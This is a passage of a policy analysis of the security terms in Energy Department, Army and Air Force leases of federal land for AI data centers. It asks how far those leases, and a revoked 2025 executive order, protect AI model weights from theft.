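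Three days after that order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that the January 2025 order had relied on for its terms on government use of models. It gave officials 90 days to plan for the government's access to advanced computing, including new facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". It also requires national-security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no AI supplier can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement applies to companies that sell AI to the government, not to tenants that only rent its land.

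Section 4(c) of the memorandum is the most relevant to commercial data centers. It gave the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the intelligence director and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage joint mock attacks, help vet staff, improve the physical and cyber security of data centers, and support security research that companies cannot do alone. Fist and Datta had wanted such help in exchange for stronger duties, but under the memorandum a developer on a military base can refuse the help and keep its lease.

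## Security terms at the four Energy Department sites

The Trump administration's security help for AI companies is voluntary, so a binding duty to protect a model on Energy Department land would have to come from the lease or a plan attached to it. In autumn 2025, the department invited developers to compete for leases at four sites. Its Oak Ridge request, the fullest statement of what it wanted, went further on security than the July 2025 order required. The department screened foreign owners in detail and kept the power to review a tenant's security throughout the lease, but it did not mention model weights.

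### The four competitions

The department opened the first competition in September 2025, for land at Idaho National Laboratory. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) lists about 44,000 acres as available. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a law firm's note on the briefing for bidders, lists about 100,000. Competitions for Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina followed on the same day, and then one for the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the Savannah River competition.

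| Site | Opened | Land on offer | Deadline for first bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 8 September 2025 | 44,000 to 100,000 acres | 7 November 2025, then rolling |
| Oak Ridge | 30 September 2025 | About 245 acres in two areas | 1 December 2025 |
| Savannah River | 30 September 2025 | 3,103 acres in ten tracts | 5 December 2025, apparently extended to 9 January 2026 |
| Paducah | 4 November 2025 | Portions of the former plant | 30 January 2026 |

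Sources give different deadlines for Savannah River bids. Salem (2026), in *RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed*, reported that bidding closed on 5 December, the date NNSA (2025) first announced. SamSearch's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a copy of the official notice, gives 9 January 2026. The later date is more likely because NNSA held its briefing for bidders on 9 December.

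At all four sites, the department offered land and expected the developer to pay for everything else, including power and eventual demolition. Its public announcements said, in nearly identical words, that officials would judge bids on technology, finances, and plans for permits. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), which announced the Oak Ridge competition, does not mention security as a criterion, and neither does its November announcement of the same title for Paducah. Yet the Oak Ridge request itself required a security plan, so an announcement that omits security is weak evidence about the terms of the request.

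### The security plan at Oak Ridge

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) required every bidder to submit a plan for reducing "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". The January 2025 order had named the first three as areas for its lease standards to cover. Trump's July order did not call for such a plan, so the department added it under its own leasing powers.

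Officials would review each bidder's draft security plan and could ask questions about it. After choosing a company, they would work with it on a final version tailored to its proposed activities and "the security needs of the site". Security reviews and monitoring would continue for the life of the lease, which would last 20 to 30 years plus renewals, according to a summary of the department's answers to bidders. If the department found a new risk, it could require further measures or changes to the plan. If the company could not reduce a significant risk enough, the department could end the lease.

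The Oak Ridge terms are firmer on enforcement than Biden's order, which did not require the applicant's security plan to go into the lease or anyone to inspect the site. At Oak Ridge, the plan still applies after the competition ends, and the department can discover if a tenant stops following it. The main sanction is termination, which the department will hesitate to use against a data center worth billions of dollars, but officials can try the milder step of amending the plan first.

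Biden's order was more specific about security requirements. It directed the Commerce Department to choose security standards and expressly applied them to model weights. The Oak Ridge request calls for a plan "based on existing standards" but does not name any or describe the kind of attacker a tenant should be able to stop. A company could propose FedRAMP High, an ordinary commercial certificate, or the rules the department applies to its own contractors, and these differ greatly in strictness. No government standard available in 2025 set a testable requirement for protecting weights, so a plan based only on existing standards would probably protect them no better than other files.

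Officials could still have covered model weights in the plan, because they were to tailor it to the tenant's activities, and training a leading model calls for more protection than hosting a company's payroll. But the officials negotiating the plan, or the tenant, would have had to propose this.

Security also counted for little in the ranking of bids. The department scored proposals on five factors and ranked them as follows:

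| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Return to the government (mainly rent); financial capability | Most important, and together worth more than the other three |
| Organization, experience and past performance | Next |
| Project description; project plan | Least important, and equal to each other |

The security plan was one of 17 elements of the project plan, alongside water efficiency, community impact and grid connection. *Request for Proposals*, a page on the Oak Ridge competition from the contract-listing site Sweetspot, gives a limit of 10 pages per section. If that limit covered the whole project plan, each element had little more than half a page on average. Security also counted under the organization factor, which carried slightly more weight and covered whether a bidder understood the security requirements for building on the site and was willing to follow them.

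The security plan carried little weight, but the department could reject any bid that posed an "unacceptable risk" on any factor, so a very poor plan could have ruled out a bid that offered an excellent rent. Among bids that were not rejected, a strong plan was unlikely to beat a better financial offer. A secretary applying the January 2025 order could have ranked bids the same way.

Bidders also had reason to keep their plans vague. The department warned that proposals were subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and advised companies to leave out critically sensitive proprietary details. Companies could mark passages as confidential, but the department had the final say on whether to release them. The advice to omit details was sensible because a full description of a data center's defenses would help an intruder, but it meant that officials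 were comparing outlines and would see a detailed plan only after choosing a winner.

The department treated the lease as a real estate deal. The request states that it falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases, because the department was not buying anything. The security clauses that the rulebook puts into federal contracts would not automatically apply to the tenant, so each requirement had to appear in the lease, the security plan or some other law.

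### Open land beside a laboratory

At Oak Ridge, construction is subject to the U.S. Department of Energy's security requirements, and the tenant must put up a fence or boundary marker if the department thinks one necessary. An earlier section on existing conditions, which also covers sewers and wetlands, says of both areas on offer that "there are no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions", but this describes the land before anyone builds on it.

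A tenant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory would have inherited little protection. Site Area A, 95 acres set aside for data centers, lies outside the fenced part of the laboratory, and a state highway runs between its two parcels. The controlled land and patrol roads to the west belong to the Energy Department. Although the department had advertised "secure locations" in April, the tenant would have had to supply its own guards, gates and cameras.

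Site Area B is more exposed. It covers up to 150 acres where the K-25 plant enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, and part of it is a national historical park. Tenants would share roads with neighboring owners, and people visit a museum and visitor center beside the land every day. Under agreements on preserving the site's history, the department presumed that a new building there would have to convey the size of the old plant, especially from a public viewing platform. It wrote that the building would "be constructed to draw attention". A company worried about drones, or about strangers photographing its power and cooling equipment, would want a less conspicuous building.

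Several lease requirements protect the department from the tenant. The tenant may not build or do anything that harms site security, interferes with the laboratory's work, or connects to the department's power system without permission. The department's staff may enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. This access would help an inspector check whether doors are guarded, but it also means the tenant cannot easily turn away people it did not hire. A tenant holding model weights would therefore want the lease to require escorts in the server halls.

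Savannah River had a firmer outer boundary. According to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, the listing site's page on that competition, NNSA told bidders that people entering the site would need badges and would have to follow access rules, but that staff would not need security clearances to work at the tenant's own facilities. Two of the page's file summaries wrongly attribute NNSA's request to a local electricity company and a state environmental agency, which only supplied contacts for bidders. But its account of badges and clearances is more plausible, since NNSA has little reason to demand clearances for commercial work that involves no classified information.

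A badge requirement keeps most strangers away from the tenant's buildings but does much less to protect against the tenant's own employees, who would all have badges. NNSA's answers also covered cybersecurity reviews for network connections, but Sweetspot does not report what NNSA decided. Such reviews usually protect the landlord's network from the tenant's machines and might not examine how the tenant stores its models.

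### Foreign owners, partners and equipment

The Oak Ridge rules on foreign involvement are far more specific than those in Biden's order. To be eligible, a bidder had to be organized under American law, have majority domestic ownership and control, and have a place of business in the United States. Sweetspot reports the same ownership rule for Savannah River, along with a foreign ownership review.

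The next rule excludes any "entity of concern", a category from the CHIPS and Science Act. It covers companies on several government lists, including the Commerce Department's trade blacklist and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It also covers anyone the Energy Secretary, working with intelligence officials, identifies as an unmanageable threat to national security or a threat of intellectual property theft. The act mainly restricts who can receive the department's money. Because a tenant pays the department, the act alone might not have stopped a listed company from leasing land. The department closed this gap by requiring each bidder to certify that neither it nor any project participant was an entity of concern.

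Every bidder and participant had to disclose its foreign connections and update the disclosure within 15 business days of learning about a change. Officials would review the disclosures for undue foreign influence before selection and throughout the lease. They could exclude a particular person or company from the project, reject the bid or end the lease, and the company could not appeal.

A set of proposed lease clauses goes further. Tenants would have to warn the department in advance of certain events involving a "foreign country of concern", including:

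- a change in ownership that increases such a country's stake in the tenant or a partner;
- new venture capital from a fund whose leaders have ties to such a country;
- new debts to companies based in or funded by such a country;
- sales or licenses of related technology to such a country;
- changes to the project's equipment, such as internet-connected devices from such a country, or remote access to equipment by a company from one.

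The department called these "possible" mandatory clauses, and their use would depend on the project and the negotiations. If a lease included them, officials would learn much more about the tenant's foreign ties than Biden's order guaranteed, although the order's investor term also covered American investment.

The equipment clause addresses a real weakness, since an intruder can get in through a supplier's remote access. However, it applies based on where a device comes from or where its software was written, so it would not cover an American-made network card that someone had tampered with on the way to the site. Officials could address tampering in the security plan, which has to deal with supply chain risks.

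The proposed clauses require the tenant to report changes to its board, including each director's citizenship, voting rights and shareholder ties, but they require no comparable report about the engineers who can open a model's files. The department could still exclude an individual whom its review identified, but it would first have to know about that person.

### When the AI company is a customer

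The tenant might not be the company whose models need protecting. For example, an American property company could lease Site Area A, build a data center and rent its computers to an AI developer that is 8 percent owned by a foreign government's fund.

The property company passes the ownership test. It has to certify and disclose on behalf of "project participants", and whether a customer counts as one is debatable. The company would need the department's written approval to sublease to a customer. If it instead sold computing time over a network, as cloud companies do, it would probably argue that this was not a sublease.

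The department would have had some warning, because bidders had to describe who would use the data center and for how long, including any federal use, and explain how they would cope if a major customer left. In answers to bidders, summarized by Sweetspot, officials said they would not restrict future tenants, except foreign ones. The developer in this example is American, so it would pass, and the fund's 8 percent might never come up.

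The security plan has the same gap as the lease terms in the January 2025 order. It binds the property company, but the developer controls the model weights. Officials could close the gap by requiring the property company to impose the same duties on its customers, or by naming the developer in the plan.

### The terms side by side

The next table compares the Oak Ridge and Savannah River terms with the conditions in Biden's order. The Savannah River entries are based on summaries of NNSA's files, so a term missing from those entries may still be in the files.

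| | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge request | Savannah River, as summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Standards chosen by Commerce, written into the lease | Covered by the security plan; fence if the department wants one | Badges and access rules for entering the site |
| Cybersecurity | Standards chosen by Commerce; later hardware rules based on FedRAMP High | Covered by the security plan, "based on existing standards" | NNSA took a position on reviews of network connections |
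| Personnel | Access requirements in the applicant's plan; no clearances | No vetting rule; officials can exclude a person after a foreign influence review | No clearances at the tenant's facilities |
| Foreign ownership | Reports on investors; secretaries can limit named people | Majority US ownership, bar on entities of concern, disclosures, continuing review | Majority US ownership and a foreign influence review |
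| Model weights | Named in the lease clause | Not mentioned | None reported |
| Evaluation of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute; recurring assessments | None | None reported |
| Government use | Access to models for national security | Bidder may offer computing to the department | None reported |
| Checks after signing | Yearly review of the hardware rules, but no inspections required | Security reviews and monitoring for the life of the lease | None reported |

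The biggest difference is that the January 2025 order would have given the government a role in testing and using AI models, while at Oak Ridge the department asked about computing. Bidders could offer researchers time on their machines, and the department sought ways to support the laboratory's own computing needs from October 2028. Any such deal would be separate from access to a tenant's model, and the project had to be viable without the deal.

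Less is known about the terms at Idaho and Paducah. In *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, a law firm's summary of the Idaho request, McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the department wanted "secure, scalable" infrastructure for training or running models, but they list no security conditions. The Oak Ridge request uses the same phrase and has the same three lease periods and choice of project types. The two requests evidently share a template, so the Idaho request may well have asked for a security plan too, which a summary written to attract clients could easily have left out.

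According to Hogan Lovells, the department would not supply fiber connections, electricity from its own lines or water rights at the Idaho site. A tenant would have to arrange its own network, separate from the laboratory's. That separation would protect the laboratory if someone broke into the tenant's systems. But the tenant would also control the connection through which a thief would try to send out a stolen model, with no limit on its speed unless the lease set one.

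The department's announcements about Paducah describe power plants, jobs and electricity prices in some detail, and do not describe security terms.

### Where the four sites stand

When the department chose the four sites in July 2025, it expected it could select partners by the end of that year, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. It did not announce selections at Savannah River and Paducah until July 2026.

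At Savannah River, NNSA (2026) chose Amentum, an engineering and government services company, on 20 July to negotiate a phased lease. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear power. NNSA stated that the selection was not a final lease award and that any agreement would depend on permits, "safety and security evaluations" and other federal approvals. Officials could therefore still ask for better protection of models before signing, but the announcement does not specify what the evaluations would examine.

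Nine days later, the department announced a partnership to redevelop part of the Paducah site. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a private investment of more than $100 billion in a 1.8-gigawatt campus. Brookfield, an investment firm with Canadian roots, will develop and run the data centers, and the power company NextEra Energy will build gas plants and batteries for them. Under a rule like Oak Ridge's, officials would have had to settle the question of Brookfield's ownership early. The announcement gives no details of the company that will hold the lease.

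It is unclear whether the Paducah partners have signed a lease. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported that the companies and the department had "signed a partnership". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026), published the following week, places the project on about 785 acres of "leased land". This suggests a signed lease, but it could equally describe the plan, since the article also uses the future tense for the development. Neither document gives a lease date or any lease terms. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement.

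Progress at the other two sites is harder to trace. According to Hogan Lovells, the department expected to announce selections for the Idaho site by mid-December 2025. McDonald and colleagues give the date as 19 December. The department does not appear to have announced any by early August 2026. It accepts later applications on a rolling basis, so the competition may have continued.

At Oak Ridge, the department wanted to finish negotiations within 90 days of the proposal deadline, or by about 1 March 2026. Under the request, negotiations would end automatically then unless officials extended them in writing. The summer 2026 announcements about Savannah River and Paducah name no developer for Oak Ridge, so its status is uncertain. Officials may have extended negotiations without disclosing it, or the competition may have failed.

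| Site | Latest known step | Planned size | Named computing customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bidding open since September 2025; no selection apparent by early August 2026 | Not set | None |
| Oak Ridge | Proposals due 1 December 2025; outcome unclear | Not set | None |
| Savannah River | Amentum selected for negotiation, 20 July 2026 | 1 gigawatt | None |
| Paducah | Partnership with Brookfield and NextEra, 29 July 2026 | 1.8 gigawatts | None |

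The U.S. Department of Energy has also announced an energy hub at Portsmouth, another former enrichment site, which was not among the four. It describes the Paducah partnership as building on the Portsmouth model, so it may lease more land outside these competitions.

### Who would use the computing

The announcements do not name a company that will run AI models at Savannah River or Paducah. Amentum and Brookfield would build and operate data centers, and neither is known for developing leading models. Their customers could be AI laboratories, cloud companies, government agencies or a mix. According to Sweetspot, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sent people to the Savannah River briefing. Their attendance shows interest in the site, but not that any of them plans to use it.

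The department's announcements also do not mention plans to train a frontier model at any of the four sites. Both selected projects are large enough for such training, even at the gigawatt scale that Biden's drafters had in mind. Tamborrino reported that about 1.2 gigawatts of Paducah's 1.8-gigawatt utility supply would go to computing.

Oak Ridge would probably be too small for training on that scale. The Paducah plan averages about 2.3 megawatts per acre. At that density, all the Oak Ridge land would support about 560 megawatts, and Site Area A alone about 220. The comparison is rough, because the Paducah land may include space for more than data centers, and the department let Oak Ridge bidders place part of a project elsewhere. A site of that size could still hold the weights of a frontier model trained somewhere else, and they would be just as valuable to a thief there.

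The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, and Tamborrino gives 2032 for the full campus. Both dates are at least three years after the January 2025 order's target for full operation. The delay makes it harder to tell whether a site with 1.2 gigawatts of computing would be leading or ordinary by then, and its status as a frontier AI data center under Biden's definition would have depended on that.

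Customers may also sign up long after the lease and the first security plan. A campus that starts by running finished models for ordinary businesses could take on a leading AI laboratory in its fifth year. The Oak Ridge terms would let officials reopen the plan then, because the department reserved the right to keep reviewing security and to require changes. The department has not announced a similar power for Paducah, where a customer is likely to arrive sooner.

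## Security terms for data centers on military bases

The Army chose companies to negotiate for land at two bases in March 2026, four months before the Energy Department announced its choices for Savannah River and Paducah. Like the Energy Department at Oak Ridge, the Army asked bidders for a security plan. The terms made public so far protect the bases and the Army's own computing more than they protect commercial tenants' data. The Defense Department apparently never wrote the hardware rules that could have reduced that difference.

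### How an enhanced use lease works

The armed forces are offering the land through enhanced use leases, which let a company build on land that a base wants to keep but does not currently need. Section 2667 of Title 10 authorizes these leases, and it would also have governed leases on military land under the January 2025 order. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces conditional lease awards for domestic critical mineral processing facilities* (2026), the government keeps title to the land and the Army "acts purely as a landlord". The company pays to design, build, operate, secure and eventually remove the facility, and posts a bond to cover the removal when the lease ends.

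Rent must at least equal the land's fair market value, but the company can pay it in cash or in kind. According to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*, the Air Force seeks cash, while the Army prefers electricity, computing power or infrastructure on the base.

Much of this matches Biden's plan, under which tenants would also have paid market rent, owned their buildings and covered the cost of dismantling them. But his order also specified what departments had to ask bidders, how they had to judge the answers and which kinds of provision each lease had to contain, as Gibson Dunn explained in January 2025. An enhanced use lease has no such list of requirements for AI security, so the military service offering the land decides what to include.

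The services also have a different aim from Biden, who wanted sites for frontier AI data centers. The Army offered land for any "commercial data center", and the objective in its notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), is to "maximize the financial return" from the land. A security requirement that lowers what a bidder will pay works against that objective. The Army reserved the right to pass over the highest offer, so it could have chosen a better-protected project at a lower rent, but the notice does not commit it to do so.

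### What the Army asked for

The notice, dated 21 January 2026, offered 50-year leases on four bases: Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas. It requires the tenant to obey all applicable laws and not interfere with the base's work. It contains no cybersecurity standard or rule on foreign ownership, and it does not mention model weights. Such terms could still be in the sample lease attached to the request, which bidders had to accept to bid.

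The request went further than the notice. Bidders had to propose a plan to reduce "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks", according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge request uses the same wording, so one probably borrowed from the other or both used a common model. The Energy Department also set out how it would review the plan, monitor the tenant and end the lease over a serious risk. The accounts of the Army request describe none of these steps and mention no standard the plan had to meet.

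The Army left physical security largely to the developer. According to Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy that summarized the request for potential contractors, the developer must provide perimeter fencing and police and fire protection, as well as roads, parking and at least 100 megawatts of its own power generation. The consultancy reports no rule on vetting the developer's staff.

The Army's rules on foreign ownership are less clear. For its mineral processing leases, the Army used the same test of American ownership and control as the Energy Department did at Oak Ridge, and it may well have used that test for data centers too. But it does not apply the test to every enhanced use lease. In January 2026 it chose the Korean-owned Hanwha Defense USA to build a munitions factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The Army therefore seems to decide for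 each competition whether to apply the test.

Even a strict majority rule would reveal little about the companies the Army later chose, because both are backed by investment funds. The Carlyle Group manages $477 billion for pension funds and other investors. An American firm can control a fund in which a foreign government has a large stake. Under Biden's investor term, a department could have asked for the names of the project's investors, regardless of the nationality of the firm managing their money.

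The Army also told bidders that "substantive lease terms and clauses are not subject to further negotiation". It could therefore have put a security standard in the sample lease, and every bidder would have had to include the cost in its bid. If the sample lease has no such standard, the rule makes adding one later awkward, although the Army kept the power to amend the request at any time. The terms turned out to be less fixed than the notice suggested, since the Army then entered talks with the winners to "finalize lease and other terms".

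### The Army's selections

On 26 March 2026 the Army conditionally selected Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) describes CyrusOne as jointly owned by funds managed by the investment firms KKR and BlackRock. The selections gave each company an exclusive negotiating period, not a lease.

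| Offer | Bases | Proposals due | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold (Tennessee), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Robins (Georgia) | 14 November 2025 | No selection reported |
| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss, Dugway, Fort Hood, Fort Bragg | 23 February 2026 | Carlyle and CyrusOne selected for negotiation at the first two |
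| Air Force, April 2026 | Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear (all Alaska) | 29 June 2026 | No selection reported |
| Army, November 2026 | Nine bases, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg | 18 January 2027 | Still open |

Fort Bliss is the more advanced project. The Army told reporters in April that it wanted about 100 megawatts of computing there in 2027 and that the complex would need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029. The 2029 figure is three times the scale Biden's drafters planned for, so a finished campus would almost certainly have counted as a frontier AI data center under his order. Carlyle and the Army have not named an AI developer as a customer.

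Neither company appears to have signed a lease. In Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*, an Army spokesperson said the environmental review had to come first. El Paso's member of Congress, Veronica Escobar (2026), wrote in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* on 21 May that the Army expected to start the review after the two sides signed a preliminary term sheet and to finish it by the end of the year. On 25 June the Army still described both awards as conditional. Signing a lease by early December would have required finishing the review ahead of an already short schedule.

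The Army announced no winner for Fort Hood or Fort Bragg, and in late November it offered both again along with seven other bases. The new leases run for 25 years instead of 50, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. The Army will consider power plants alone but wants one with every data center, and Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, quotes the notice as ruling out any proposal for "a data center-only". Neither article reports a change to the security terms, but press coverage of the offer is mostly about power, water and local opposition, so a new security clause could easily have gone unnoticed.

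### The Air Force would move the fence

The Air Force was the first to request lease proposals, in October 2025. Under its notice, copied in GovernmentContracts.us' *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), a selected company could still end up without a lease if negotiations failed. CoStar's survey of both programs, written while the Alaska competition was open, lists the Army's two selections and none by the Air Force. It is unclear whether the Air Force has selected a company since then.

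The Air Force has been more open than the Army about how a commercial data center would fit into a base. It stated in its published answers to common questions that the data centers would mainly serve commercial customers, and that it neither required nor guaranteed any use of its own. An Air Force unit that wanted computing from one would negotiate a separate agreement outside the lease. The only service the Air Force required was the first right to power during a grid outage, if the developer brought a dedicated power source.

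The Air Force was asked whether construction workers and data center operators would have to pass through base security every day. It replied that it would make "every effort" to set up a new perimeter and "move the fence" so that people could reach the site without entering the base. The tenant's staff would have to meet the base's security requirements only where the location made this impossible.

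The policy makes sense for both parties. Thousands of construction workers queuing at the main gate would slow the project and burden the guards, and the Air Force would rather keep them away from its aircraft. But the policy also removes most of the protection a tenant might have expected on a military base. The data center would be on Air Force land, but its separate fence would put it outside the base for most security purposes. Airmen would not check badges at its gate, and its staff would not have gone through the base's checks.

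### What the base protects and what it cannot

Army officials have described a base location as a form of protection for data centers. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, told reporters that building on military installations was useful because "we have to protect those servers". C4ISRNET's *Army debuts data operations center to serve as information hub* (2026) similarly suggested that a base could provide extra security for data centers, which are vulnerable to cyber and physical attack.

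Physical attack on data centers is a concern. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March 2026. A base has soldiers nearby, people watching for threats and a commander with a reason to respond, but the protection depends on the data center's location. The Fort Bliss plot is beside the fence line and close to homes. Escobar wrote that the Army had rejected sites farther inside because they could interfere with training and testing, although the base covers more land than Rhode Island. Nieberg found a similar pattern in the documents for the other Texas base and for Fort Bragg, where some plots lie within half a mile of housing.

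Escobar also reported that the Army had not completed its anti-terrorism and force protection assessments at Fort Bliss, and she asked for a classified briefing on the threats. By then the Army had already selected the plot and the company. The assessments could still lead to thicker walls, greater setbacks or extra guards, but they would come too late to guide the choice of site.

A base offers much less against theft over a network, because an intruder with a stolen password never meets a guard.

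| Threat | What a location on a base could add | What would have to come from the lease or the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger walking in | Patrols nearby; gate checks if the site is inside the fence | Fence, guards and locks around the data center |
| A drone or a bomb | Warning, and perhaps a response by base forces | Setbacks, strong walls, protected power and cooling |
| A stolen password | Nothing | Login controls, monitoring, limits on outgoing data |
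| An employee copying weights | A background check, if staff must meet base rules | Limits on who can read the weights; approval by several people |
| Tampered equipment | Little | Checks on suppliers and on installed software |

Model weights are most exposed to the threats in the last three rows, where being on a base gives the least protection. Protection against those threats depends on the tenant's security plan and how the lease treats that plan. Nothing the Army or Air Force has published requires a commercial tenant to limit outgoing data or control access to weights. A tenant may do both anyway to protect its business, and an AI developer renting the space may insist on it.

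### Whether the Army's share protects the rest

The Army expects to receive "a key portion" of the computing at Fort Bliss and Dugway as rent, its spokesperson said, and to let the developers sell the excess commercially. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would use its portion for AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms. At Fort Bliss, according to the Texas Tribune, Carlyle would use most of the capacity and the military would have "a more secure portion", which suggests that the site would have two levels of protection.

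Strict rules already exist for the Army's portion. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that when a federal agency becomes a data center's customer, procurement rules apply. These rules typically bring security controls, incident reporting, audit rights and data-handling requirements. The paper's example is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a Defense Department scheme for checking how well contractors protect sensitive government information. The lease is a separate legal instrument with its own duties on matters such as environmental review, inspection and restoring the land.

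Computing received as rent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the Army would be getting a service without buying it in the usual way. The Army could sign a separate contract for its portion or copy the same controls into the lease. Either option would protect the Army's information and the machines that handle it, but wouldn't automatically cover a commercial customer's model on other machines.

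Suppose the Army takes a tenth of the first 100 megawatts at Fort Bliss and an AI developer rents the rest. The Army's equipment is in a locked hall with its own network, and an assessor checks both every year. The developer's model weights are in the next building. Anything the two halls share helps protect the weights, such as the outer fence, the guards and perhaps background checks on electricians who work in both. The Army's login rules and monitoring don't protect them, because they apply only inside the Army's hall.

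The usual way to protect a sensitive system in a shared building is to give it its own staff, network and management software. Each of these steps would make the Army's data safer, but the building's commercial users would benefit less from the Army's security.

Rules that apply to a whole company could offer broader protection. If the Army's work were classified, Carlyle's operating company or CyrusOne would need a facility clearance, which carries duties to guard against insider threats. Those duties would help against a dishonest technician employed by the operator. But the AI developer would still be only a customer, with no clearance and no duty to the Army, and its own staff would control access to the weights.

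The Army could extend its standards to the commercial halls with a clause in the lease. It has a military reason to consider one, because an attacker who controls the commercial side might reach shared power or cooling equipment and shut down the Army's machines. Securing the shared equipment would be enough to prevent such an attack, though. A clause on customers' model weights would need a different justification, closer to Biden's argument that the theft of a private company's model harms the country. The Air Force has little military reason to extend its standards this way, because it has not asked for computing capacity at its sites.

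### The hardware rules that never came

The January 2025 order would have given both services the same minimum security requirements. Section 4(i) required the Secretary of Defense to issue hardware rules for every frontier site his department managed, whoever the customer was. Those rules would have applied to servers in the commercial halls as well as the Army's.

The department apparently neither proposed nor issued the rules. The order's revocation, recorded in notes to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack, came almost six months before they were due. Revoking an order does not by itself cancel regulations a department has already adopted, so any finished rules would probably have remained in force until the department withdrew them. The services would then have had to warn bidders about them, but the Army's notice and the Air Force's answers mention no such rules. The department may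 have written an internal draft, but it would not have been binding.

The rules were due on 14 January 2026, a week before the date on the Army's notice. If the department had met that deadline, companies bidding for Fort Bliss and Dugway would have known which FedRAMP High controls applied to their hardware, and what penalties they faced, before their proposals were due in February.
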